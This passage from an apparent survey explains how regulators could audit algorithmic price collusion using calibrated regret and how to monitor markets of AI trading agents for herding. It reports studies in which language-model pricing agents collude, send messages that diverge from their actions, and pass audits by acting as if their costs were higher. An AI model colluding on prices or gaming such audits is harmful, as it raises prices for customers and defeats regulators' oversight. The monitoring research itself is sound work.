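Replacing $10 with $8 would have gained the shop $32 over four rounds. Replacing $8 with $10 would have lost it $20, so the best plan leaves those two rounds alone. The shop's calibrated regret is $32 / 6, or $5.33 per round. In general,

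R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost, pₜ is its price in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ maps each price to a replacement price. Rounds with the same price must get the same replacement, so σ can't use hindsight to pick out individual rounds.

Any learner makes mistakes at first, so Hartline and his co-authors define non-collusion as *vanishing* calibrated regret, meaning that R approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Known algorithms achieve this whatever the rivals do. If every seller achieves it, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no seller would gain by replacing any of its prices, even given what that price reveals about its rivals' prices. In a market with two sellers, the average price then converges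 to the competitive price, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. By contrast, each of the two sellers charging 1.80 in Calvano's simulated market has a regret of 0.037 per round, the amount it would gain by undercutting the other.

The definition allows sellers' prices to move together. Two hotels in a business district may both charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, without either having any regret.

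### Estimating sales that never happened

A real shop knows how many items it sold at $10, but not how many it would have sold at $8. The audit fills this gap with randomness. In each round, the seller records the probability of choosing each price, draws one at random, and records its sales. The auditor then estimates the sales at each price p:

estimated xₜ(p) = actual sales / probability of p, if the seller charged p; otherwise 0

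Suppose the shop chooses $8 with probability 0.1 in a round when it would sell 9 items at that price. The auditor's estimate is 9 / 0.1 = 90 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 9, the correct number. Each single estimate is far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many rounds. The rival chooses its price at the same time, so it can't react to the draw until the next round. The auditor therefore doesn't need a model of demand or of the rival.

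Estimates for rarely used prices are very noisy, so the 2024 test requires the seller to give every price a minimum probability in every round. With ten prices and a minimum of 0.5 percent, an existing program can comply by choosing a price completely at random in 5 percent of rounds. Hartline and colleagues prove that this adds at most 5 percent of the highest price to the program's regret, provided the program performs as well when it skips random rounds. The seller must also prove that it drew its prices from the recorded probabilities, which they suggest doing with cryptography.

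Low regret requires some randomness, as Hartline (2026) proves in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If a program is deterministic, an adversary can predict its next choice and make that choice earn 0 and every other choice earn 1. The program then earns nothing. But it must have chosen at least one of the options in no more than half of the rounds, so always choosing that option would have earned 1 in at least half of them.

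Some sellers have good reasons never to charge certain prices, such as a shop that prefers $2.99 to $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) lets such sellers pass by testing *pessimistic* regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. Sales do not rise with price, so at an untried price the seller could have sold at most what it would have sold at the next lower price it had some chance of charging. If it had no chance of charging anything lower, the auditor assumes it could have sold to the whole market. If the shop had charged $10 with certainty in round 1, the auditor would assume ten sales at $8 and a gain of $10, although the true gain was $6. The burden is therefore on the seller to try enough prices to show that it is competitive.

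The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. *Plausible* regret is the lowest regret at any cost in a range that the regulator considers possible. The refined test calculates the lowest pessimistic regret over that range and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target level of regret. With enough rounds, the test has two guarantees:

- A seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α.
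- A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range fails with probability at least 1 − α.

A sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, π is the smallest probability of any price the seller might charge, and sales are a share of the market. Let r be 5 percent of the highest price and α be 5 percent. With two prices, each with a probability of at least 10 percent, the formula gives about 2 million rounds. With ten prices, each with a probability of at least 1 percent, it gives about 6.8 billion. Hartline and his co-authors accept that the audit is more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may often be enough in practice, but the test's margin of error comes from the same calculation.

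### A counterfactual rule that one trace can answer

Calibrated regret is counterfactual because it depends on what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. But the auditor can decide whether the seller passes from one long trace, because "estimated regret plus the margin is at most 2r" is an ordinary trace property once the log includes the probabilities. Each occasional $8 among the $10s is a small experiment within the run, and together these experiments provide the evidence that other runs would have provided. Checking a counterfactual rule therefore does not always require several observed runs or a model of the market.

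The log determines the verdict but not the true regret, because two markets with different hidden demand could produce the same log. The guarantees make a misleading log unlikely. The experiments also show only what a different price would have earned in the same round, not how rivals would have priced a month later if the seller had charged less all along. A regulator cannot use this method after the fact if nobody randomized. Jane Street did not use recorded random draws to decide when to buy bank shares, so SEBI cannot use the method to estimate where the index would have been without those purchases.

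A pass also applies only to the run that was audited. Suppose a program secretly tosses a coin before the first round and then either colludes or competes forever. Any one log shows only one of these behaviors. Hartline and colleagues use this example to prove that no test of a single log can reliably estimate the program's average regret over all its possible runs. A limit on that average would be a hyperproperty, like the cap on a seller's average markup over all its runs. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller whose coin landed on competition should pass, even if the auditor knows about the coin.

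### Why comparing with one fixed price is not enough

Computer scientists often use a weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The two measures agree in the six-round example because charging $8 in every round would also have gained $32. They can disagree when there are three or more prices.

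Hartline and colleagues describe a market where each customer values each of two sellers' products at a random amount between 0 and 1. The first seller's cost is 0.1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognize customers who value neither product above 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, matching its rival. The first seller's expected profits per customer are as follows.

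| First seller's prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.66 for others (actual) | 0.1780 |
| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0.1773 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.60 for others | 0.1911 |

No single price would have earned the seller more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Best-in-hindsight regret misses this loss because profit from low-value customers offsets the money the seller gives up by not undercutting its rival. Calibrated regret detects the loss by measuring the rounds at 0.66 separately.

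The weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when neither seller has private information. Many common learning algorithms rarely choose a price that would have earned clearly less over the past rounds than another price. Hartline and colleagues construct a market where a rival steers such a learner into charging more than the competitive price in a fixed share of the rounds. Both sellers have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, but they earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, so they could not both have vanishing calibrated regret.

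### High prices without threats

A seller with low calibrated regret can still charge high prices if its rival's regret is high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study two sellers with no costs, where the cheaper one serves the whole market and the highest possible price is 1. The competitive price is close to 0. One seller uses a learner with vanishing calibrated regret. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever happens.

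In one such distribution, the second seller charges exactly 1 with probability 1/e, about 0.37. Otherwise it charges between 0.37 and 1, so that for any x in that range, the probability that it charges more than x is 0.37/x. If the learner charges x, it wins the market with that probability and earns 0.37 on average, whatever x is. A slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, so the learner settles there and wins only when the second seller charges 1. Each seller then earns about 0.37 per round, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report the same fraction of the monopoly price, 2/e, from their numerical work.

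The second seller makes no threats, since it ignores what the learner does. Yet neither seller has a reason to change its algorithm. The second could earn about 0.98 per round at first by always charging 0.98, but the learner would soon undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

In this market, the learner would pass a regret test, but its rival would fail because it earns 0.37 in rounds when it could have earned 0.98. A regulator that audited only the learner would find nothing wrong, even though prices are near the monopoly level. Every seller therefore has to pass the test, including one that draws prices from a fixed list without learning software.

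The second seller fails the audit even though its strategy maximizes its long-run profit. Hartline and colleagues intend this result. They count it as collusion when a seller keeps its price above the best one for the current round because it correctly expects rivals to respond to a cut.

### Hidden costs and noisy bids

The regret of the shop in the six-round example depends on what the auditor assumes about its cost.

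| Assumed cost | Calibrated regret per round |
|---|---|
| $4 (true cost) | $5.33 |
| $5 | $2.67 |
| $6 | $0 |
| $7 | $0.67 |

If the regulator knows that the cost is between $3 and $5, the shop's plausible regret is $2.67. If the range extends to $7, the shop's plausible regret is zero, because its prices would be sensible for a shop whose cost was $6. Colluding sellers can therefore pass the audit by behaving as though their costs were higher.

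A program can also produce this result by accident. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and no memory of past prices, so neither could punish the other. After a million rounds, they had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who considered a cost of 0.3 plausible would pass it.

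These comparisons used the estimates without the margin of error. If the programs spread their random choices evenly over the 19 available prices, the formal margin after a million rounds would be about 150, so every seller would fail the audit, even though no seller's regret could exceed 0.95. The estimates seem far more accurate than the guarantee implies, but a regulator would need more data to rely on the guarantee.

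Hartline and his co-authors suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry and requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter. A log would help with accidental cases like the simulation, where the program had the correct cost, but it would not stop a seller from entering a false cost.

Random variation can hide coordination as well. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider auctions where bids vary for reasons an auditor can't explain. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently, but only 1/2 when they always bid the same amount. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. Coordinated bidders have some regret, but so do honest bidders whose bids vary just as much, because random variation moves their bids away from the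 best ones. In the simulations, the coordinated bidders' regret was no higher than the honest bidders', so a threshold that passed the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. The result depends on the variation being noise, which Xu and colleagues consider plausible but have not proved for real auctions.

### Low regret and the law

US law requires proof of an agreement, which high regret does not provide. Sellers who had agreed on prices by email would still be breaking the law even if their regret was low. Hartline and colleagues propose a new rule that would make failing the audit illegal in itself, regardless of the effect on customers. Sellers whose programs are bad at maximizing profit would also fail. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in this, because good algorithms are readily available and sellers want to make money anyway.

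The proposal responds to an objection that Judge Stephen Breyer raised in a 1988 case, when he asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Requiring low calibrated regret is one such order, and a firm can comply by using a known algorithm.

The same group has since criticized rules that target information instead of outcomes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that learning with vanishing calibrated regret can unavoidably create valuable information. Their simplest example has three actions, whose payoffs change halfway through. With 100 rounds, the payoffs are:

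| | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | +½ | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a learner must have no calibrated regret at any point. Because it can't know that the payoffs will change, it has to choose action 1 throughout the first half, which earns it 25. In the second half it can choose action 1 at most 25 times, since beyond that it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3. It can't choose action 3 in that half, because action 2 earns more. It therefore chooses action 2 at least 25 times and finishes with at least 25, whereas no single action would have earned more than 0. The learner earns more because its choices have come to reflect the state of its surroundings. Hartline et al. prove a similar result for many pairs of learners that respond only to their own payoffs.

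They conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also ban competitive learning. That follows for a complete ban, but it is a weaker criticism of the measures they cite, which include the RealPage lawsuit and the new laws in California and New York. The learners in the theorem never see a rival's data. A landlord's program that learned only from its own leases could create this kind of information and still comply with RealPage's settlement. The paper recommends closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data pooled from competitors, along with legal protection for algorithms that pass statistical tests.

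### Where a forced price cut would give a different answer

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that the choice of audit depends on what an authority may see, which is a matter for regulation. A regret test requires only a seller's log with its probabilities, while a forced deviation requires a market in which the authority can intervene. The two tests might give conflicting results.

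Tran and Yu's "deterred" agents kept their prices high but did not respond to a forced price cut, so that test shows no enforcement of a cartel. But either agent could have earned more by charging 10 percent less in any round, so both would fail a regret test. The "matching" agents retaliated against the cut but charged the same prices as the "deterred" agents, so they would fail as well. If the agents tried other prices at random, as the audit requires, each random price cut would also be a small forced deviation, and an auditor with both sellers' logs could check how the other seller responded.

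The opposite conflict could arise in Calvano's market if two sellers charged the competitive price of 1.47, apart from rare random trials. Suppose each would drop its price to cost for 100 rounds if the other undercut it three times in a row. Random trials would almost never trigger this, so both sellers would have low regret and, with enough data, would pass the audit. An experimenter who forced one seller to undercut the other three times in a row would start a price war. The threat costs customers nothing while prices are competitive, but it could keep prices high if they ever rose.

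## Monitoring whole markets of AI agents

A regret test or a forced price cut examines at most a few sellers, but some risks appear only across many agents at many firms. One is herding, in which traders buy or sell together because they copy one another or react to the same thing.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on trading agents built on language models and noted which records each study kept. They concluded that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd, collude, manipulate prices or fail together. Even a firm's complete records of its own agents would not cover the orders of other firms' agents. They also found that no study had kept enough records to reconstruct even one decision, which would require the agent's inputs, its reasoning, the model version, the purpose of the order and any human approval.

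### When every agent keeps its limit

Suppose 2,500 agents trade a stock that costs $100. Traders exchange 10 million shares of it a day, and its price typically moves by 2 percent a day. Each agent may buy or sell at most 1,000 shares daily. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates AI investment advisers and uses a square-root rule for their effect on prices. A simple version is:

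price change = daily volatility × √(net shares traded / daily volume)

| What the agents do | Net shares traded | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sells 1,000 shares | 1,000 | $0.02 |
| Each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 1,000 | Typically 50,000 | $0.14 |
| All 2,500 agents sell 1,000 | 2,500,000 | $1.00 |

Every agent keeps its limit in all three cases, but the price moves 50 times as far in the last as in the first. An exchange that merged the agents' records could cap the total instead:

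G (−500,000 ≤ total net trades today ≤ 500,000)

A cap on the agents' total sales is a trace property of the joint trace. Separate limits could guarantee the same cap only if each agent were limited to 200 shares, which would stop an agent from selling 1,000 shares on a day when nobody else was selling. The drawback of capping the total is that after 500 agents have each sold 1,000 shares, the next sale breaks the cap, although it is no larger or more suspicious than the earlier ones.

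### Margins, order correlation and concentration

One obvious way for a supervisor to measure a market of sellers is by their average markup, also called the price–cost margin. The supervisor must choose whether to average over sellers or over items sold. If one seller sells 900 items at a markup of $1 and another sells 100 at $6, the average per seller is $3.50 but the average per item is only $1.50. The market would therefore exceed a $3 cap on the per-seller average but not on the per-item average. The supervisor also needs reliable cost records, as an auditor would in Calvano's market.

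The supervisor can measure how closely traders' orders move together. Kohli shows that totals are enough for this, without each client's trading history, which comparing every pair would require.

1. Each agent subtracts its average daily order from today's and divides the result by its standard deviation. The resulting number averages 0 and has a variance of 1.
2. The platforms add up these numbers across all N agents to get a daily total, S.
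3. The supervisor squares S and averages the squares over many days.

Squaring the sum produces N products of an agent's number with itself, which average 1, and N(N − 1) products of two different agents' numbers, which average their mean correlation ρ. Therefore

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

Dividing N² by this average gives the effective number of independent traders. For 1,000 agents:

| Mean correlation | Average of S² | Effective number of traders |
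|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 50,950 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 300,700 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The platforms can keep even their own totals private with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum. In a simple version, two platforms agree on a random number, then one adds it to its total and the other subtracts it from its own. They can also add noise so that the published sum reveals very little about any one client. The supervisor then subtracts the variance of the noise from the average of S².

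With 750 trading days of data (about three years) and little noise, the estimated effective number is typically off by about 5 percent. With 60 days, Kohli's formula gives an error of about 18 percent. A supervisor who wants a precise figure therefore has to average over years, which could hide a short episode of herding in a crisis.

An older measure, from the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, needs only counts of buyers and sellers. If 70 of 100 traders in a stock are buying, compared with half of traders across all stocks, the gap is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the average gap that chance alone would produce, about 4 points, gives a measure of 16 points.

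A supervisor can also measure how many agents depend on the same model. The usual index is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.10 for ten equal providers and 1 for a monopoly. Kohli calculates 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide use. Kohli estimates that, at that concentration, AI advisers' views would be as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. Spreading the clients over many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different providers' models often agree.

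Kohli tested such measures in 240 simulated economies, using their values from the first half of each simulation to predict the size of the worst five-day falls that the agents caused in the second half. The score is R², the share of the variation that a forecast explains. A negative score means the forecast is worse than always guessing the average.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Concentration on model providers | −0.01 |
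| Correlation of agents' orders | 0.01 |
| Variability of the agents' combined orders | 0.35 |
| Index of combined orders, market volatility and price impact | 0.56 |

The poor result for correlation is not very surprising, because the measure ignores order size. If each of the 2,500 agents could sell only 10 shares, selling together would produce the same correlation but move the price by 10 cents instead of a dollar.

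Concentration also failed because the large falls in the simulations came from shared risk rules, such as selling whenever volatility rises, which made clients sell everything at once. The models' opinions mostly led clients to swap one stock for another. Combining more varied rules, sales spread over several days and a limit on the agents' share of trading reduced the worst falls by 63 percent, whereas adding providers had almost no effect. Concentration did matter when a single provider went wrong. False bad news that reached only the dominant provider's agents lowered the index by 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

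These results depend on Kohli's assumptions about how advisers behave, but they are a good reason for a supervisor to collect total orders and details of risk rules before relying on a count of model providers. Volatility would be a poor substitute, since it rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent a year when the agents held 15 percent of the market.

### Acting alike without agreeing

Suppose two agents always sell when volatility passes 20 percent. They may have the same off-the-shelf risk rule, or their owners may have agreed to sell together. The joint trace, including the correlation, is the same in both cases, as with landlords who follow the same pricing software. Before the crash of October 1987, according to Kohli, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that sold as prices fell. Those formulas could produce a wave of selling without any agreement.

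One way to separate the explanations is to remove the effect of public information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a 2026 paper on language models in financial markets, fits linear formulas that predict each model's action from market conditions, then correlates the parts of the actions that the formulas fail to predict. Comparing pairs of models from the same provider with pairs from different providers helps show how much of this correlation comes from similar training.

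The remaining correlation can arise without coordination. A rule that sells everything at 20 percent volatility is not linear, so the formula would fit it badly. The formula's errors would be similar for two agents that used this rule independently, so the agents would look coordinated.

An investigator with access to the agents can get better evidence by replaying each one on the same market data without the others' messages. If an agent still sells at the same moments, the messages did not cause the sales. But market data also include other agents' trades, which the agent may be copying. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different models does not prevent this kind of herding, because the agents still watch the same traders. The investigator also needs a replay that hides other agents' trades.

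It is unclear how readily language models copy one another. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which the models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reports that agents told to maximize profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, though they passed up most opportunities to profit this way.

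Monitors can also check whether the agents benefit from acting alike. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a pilot study of a game in which 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. The agents built on the stronger model followed the same rule and tended to choose the same side, although a well-coordinated group would have split up. Their correlation is therefore better evidence of a shared habit than of an agreement. The pilot used one pair of models and at most three runs per setting, so other models may behave differently.

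Coordination can even make firms' decisions less correlated. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, firms run by language models divided markets between them. Such firms could make quite different decisions each day while still avoiding competition. An investigator who suspects this would learn more from a forced deviation like Tran and Yu's, by making one firm enter a rival's market and observing how the others respond.

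### Reading an agent's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator might not have to infer coordination from prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this in simulated markets with the same costs and type of demand as Calvano's. Two or three copies of a language model set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the previous prices and its own accumulated profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price. Lee and Park tested nine models with two sellers and eight of those models with three.

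Lee and Park measured collusion with Calvano's profit index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. They also measured how closely the agents' written reasoning matched their conduct. With two sellers, another language model listed the causes and effects that an agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its own. Lee and Park then tested which past prices, sales and profits helped predict later ones, and scored the agreement between the two lists from 0 to 1. With three sellers, they compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict that agent's prices.

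| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Faithfulness, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | −0.55 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning in both markets, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. A seller can accurately explain that it follows its rival's price and still charge too much. Whether the price is too high depends on costs and demand, which can't be determined from that explanation.

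An agent's reasoning can still reveal its intentions. Lee and Park compared the cooperative and competitive language in agents' reasoning with whether they priced above or below their rival's last price. Language and pricing matched most closely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, so someone who read its reasoning could have learned that it meant to cooperate.

The faithfulness scores for three sellers partly measure the market rather than the reasoning. In the two runs that Lee and Park show in detail, one with GPT-5 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents mentioned every rival. GPT-5's reasoning matched the price patterns better because all its sellers' prices helped to predict one another, whereas only one of the six possible predictive links held in the Claude market. The averages are also uncertain, since each model had only six runs with three sellers. Without a forced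 price cut, the experiment can't show whether any of these sellers would have punished a rival.

Lee and Park recommend testing market prices as well as reading the agents' reasoning. They point out that such a test needs data from the whole market and may not identify the agent responsible.

### Messages and actions in a team

A bank might also run a team of agents that are supposed to cooperate. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied teams that scheduled meetings, assigned software tasks or arranged hospital transfers. In their work, collusion means that some members pursue their own aim at the team's expense. A formula F scores the team's decisions, so an auditor can calculate the team's regret:

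team regret = F(best decisions) − F(actual decisions)

To find out who benefited, the auditor calculates each agent's regret, which is how much it could have gained by changing only its own decision. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret within the coalition. If two colluding agents could each have gained 1 point and the three others could have gained 3, 4 and 5, the advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. Agents with less regret than the others are suspicious here, unlike in Hartline's audit, where high regret is suspicious.

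Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, comparing teams in which two agents had a private channel with teams that had only a public one. A language model also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from a team without the private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 models (58%) | 15 models (79%) |
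| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 models (11%) | 15 models (79%) |

The count of 11 is weak evidence that agents collude without instructions. If the channel made no difference, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall. There would then be 11 or more rises about one time in three, and 15 or more about one time in a hundred. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

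Agents' messages and actions often disagreed, which is the more useful result for a monitor. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions. Across the models, message scores had a weak negative correlation with the coalition's gains, so a high score did not reliably predict a gain.

The method suits a team whose owner can write down its goal, but competing firms share no such goal. The audit also assumes the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition. In a market, an investigator would first have to identify the members, much as they would with linked accounts.

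### What the Bank of England measures

The Bank of England has paid particular attention to herding. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In a speech on June 30, *Agents of change* (2026), she warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

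Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) whether AI models could harm financial stability. In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder for others to trade, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

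The Bank currently gathers evidence mainly by surveying firms about their use of AI and by running simulations. In Project Logos, it works with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which design features of AI portfolio managers cause herding in a simulated market. But Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied either the standard herding measure or the correlation of agents' positions to live trading by AI agents. They suggest starting with public competitions in which agents trade with real money and a blockchain records the trades.

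The October 2026 survey figures reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) support sceptics who think autonomous traders are still far off.

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Early trading results also give firms a reason to wait. In one competition that Ren and colleagues describe, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season, though newer models may do better.

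However, the survey counts firms rather than orders, so it can't show how much of the market the 2 percent represent. Herding also doesn't require AI agents to trade autonomously. If 2,500 people each accepted an AI's recommendation to sell 1,000 shares, the price in the earlier example would still fall by a dollar. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62 percent of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. A supervisor would need to measure the orders that follow AI recommendations, including those a person approves, to detect herding of this kind.

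## Runtime monitors that compare an agent's run with other runs

A market-wide kill switch stops trading after something has gone wrong. A firm that runs a trading agent can act sooner by placing a runtime enforcer between the agent and the exchange to reject orders before anyone trades against them. The enforcer has to accept or reject each order using only the information available at that moment.

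### Filtering an agent's actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached such an enforcer to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but after eating a "power pellet" it can eat the ghosts for extra points. The supervisor enforced a rule against eating ghosts. Before each move:

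1. The game gives the supervisor the current positions and the possible moves.
2. The supervisor translates these into logical facts, and a theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the program picks the most promising of the rest.
4. If the rules forbid every move, the supervisor picks the one with the best score, which is the number of rules obeyed minus the number broken.

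Each row below covers 100 games with a program that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Rules enforced | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92% |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 0.01 | 0.79 | 94% |
| Eat no blue ghosts, avoid risky places | 0.00 | 0.88 | 87% |

Some violations of the blue-ghost rule were unavoidable because Pac-Man was trapped. Others happened when Pac-Man reached a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not edible before the move, so the rule did not apply and the supervisor allowed the move. Neufeld and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a rule that steered Pac-Man away from four places in the maze.

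In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024), the supervisor consults only the rules, the available actions, and labels that describe the current state. Two situations with the same labels and actions therefore always get the same answer, so Neufeld can replace the theorem prover with a precomputed table of the number of violations for each combination of labels and action. In one test, the table took half a second to build and cut training time by more than 99 percent.

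A trading supervisor of this kind could enforce some rules about time, because a label can include some information about the past. Given the label "large order less than two seconds old", it could enforce the resting rule for the wheat program by removing the option to cancel. But the supervisor's own logic cannot express obligations over time. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) handles such obligations with a temporal logic for finite traces and penalizes the agent for violations.

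A rule about what the price would otherwise have been is much harder to enforce. The wheat trader's log can be the same with or without news of a bad harvest, so a supervisor that gets its labels from that log must allow the purchase in both cases or in neither. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, points out that the supervisor needs only a function that labels states, not a model of its environment. That is convenient in a maze, but enforcing a counterfactual rule requires a model of the environment.

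In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a component called the judge evaluates the agent during training instead. It examines the state that each action leads to, using models of several interested parties to supply arguments about whether a rule has an exception. In one example, the rule forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model supplies an argument for exempting taxis, and the police model supplies the counterargument that the exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby.

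The agent learns two estimates for each action, the expected number of violations and the expected reward. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one with the highest expected reward. The firm can remove the judge after training, so the agent then uses only its own estimates when it acts.

Looking at the result of an action would solve the power-pellet problem, because the judge would see that Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A judge for a trading agent would likewise see the price after each order, but not the price that would have formed without the order.

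### What a monitor can learn from observed runs

Some rules compare only runs that actually happened, so a monitor can check them by storing earlier runs and comparing each new run with those. *RVHyper* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) does this for HyperLTL formulas whose quantifiers over runs are all "for every". When it finds a breach, it returns the runs that prove it. In principle it has to store every run it has seen, although it can discard those that add no information. In one test it took 17 seconds to check 1,000 very short runs, which form 499,500 pairs.

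Such a monitor can prove that a pricing program breaks the secret-bit rule, but it can never prove that the program complies, because the next run might conflict with an earlier one. Finding a violation may also take a very long time, because the rule only restricts prices across trading days with the same public inputs, and such days are very rare.

Rules of the form "for every run there is another run" are worse, because a monitor may be unable to prove either compliance or a breach. Suppose a shop's program posts prices day after day, and the rule requires every run to have a partner with the opposite secret bit and the same prices:

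∀π. ∃π′. G (bit(π) ≠ bit(π′) and price(π) = price(π′))

The first run has bit 0 and a price of 12. It has no partner yet, but one may appear later, so the monitor cannot report a breach. Even if a partner does appear, the monitor cannot report compliance, because the next run may have bit 0, a price of 14 and no partner. Later runs could reverse the monitor's verdict however many it has already checked.

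*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves a general result for formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G F, where F compares the two runs at a single moment. Such a formula is impossible to monitor exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every possible state has some state that would match it. Otherwise, a run that reached an unmatchable state would prove a breach.
- Some state does not match itself. Otherwise, every run would be its own partner and the rule would hold automatically.

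The shop's rule meets both conditions. For any bit and price, we can imagine a run with the opposite bit and the same price, and no run has a bit opposite to its own.

The result assumes that the monitor has no information about the program except the runs it has observed. If the code shows that the program never charges more than 11 when the bit is 1, a single run with bit 0 and a price of 12 proves a breach, because that run can have no partner.

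### Correcting prices before a breach

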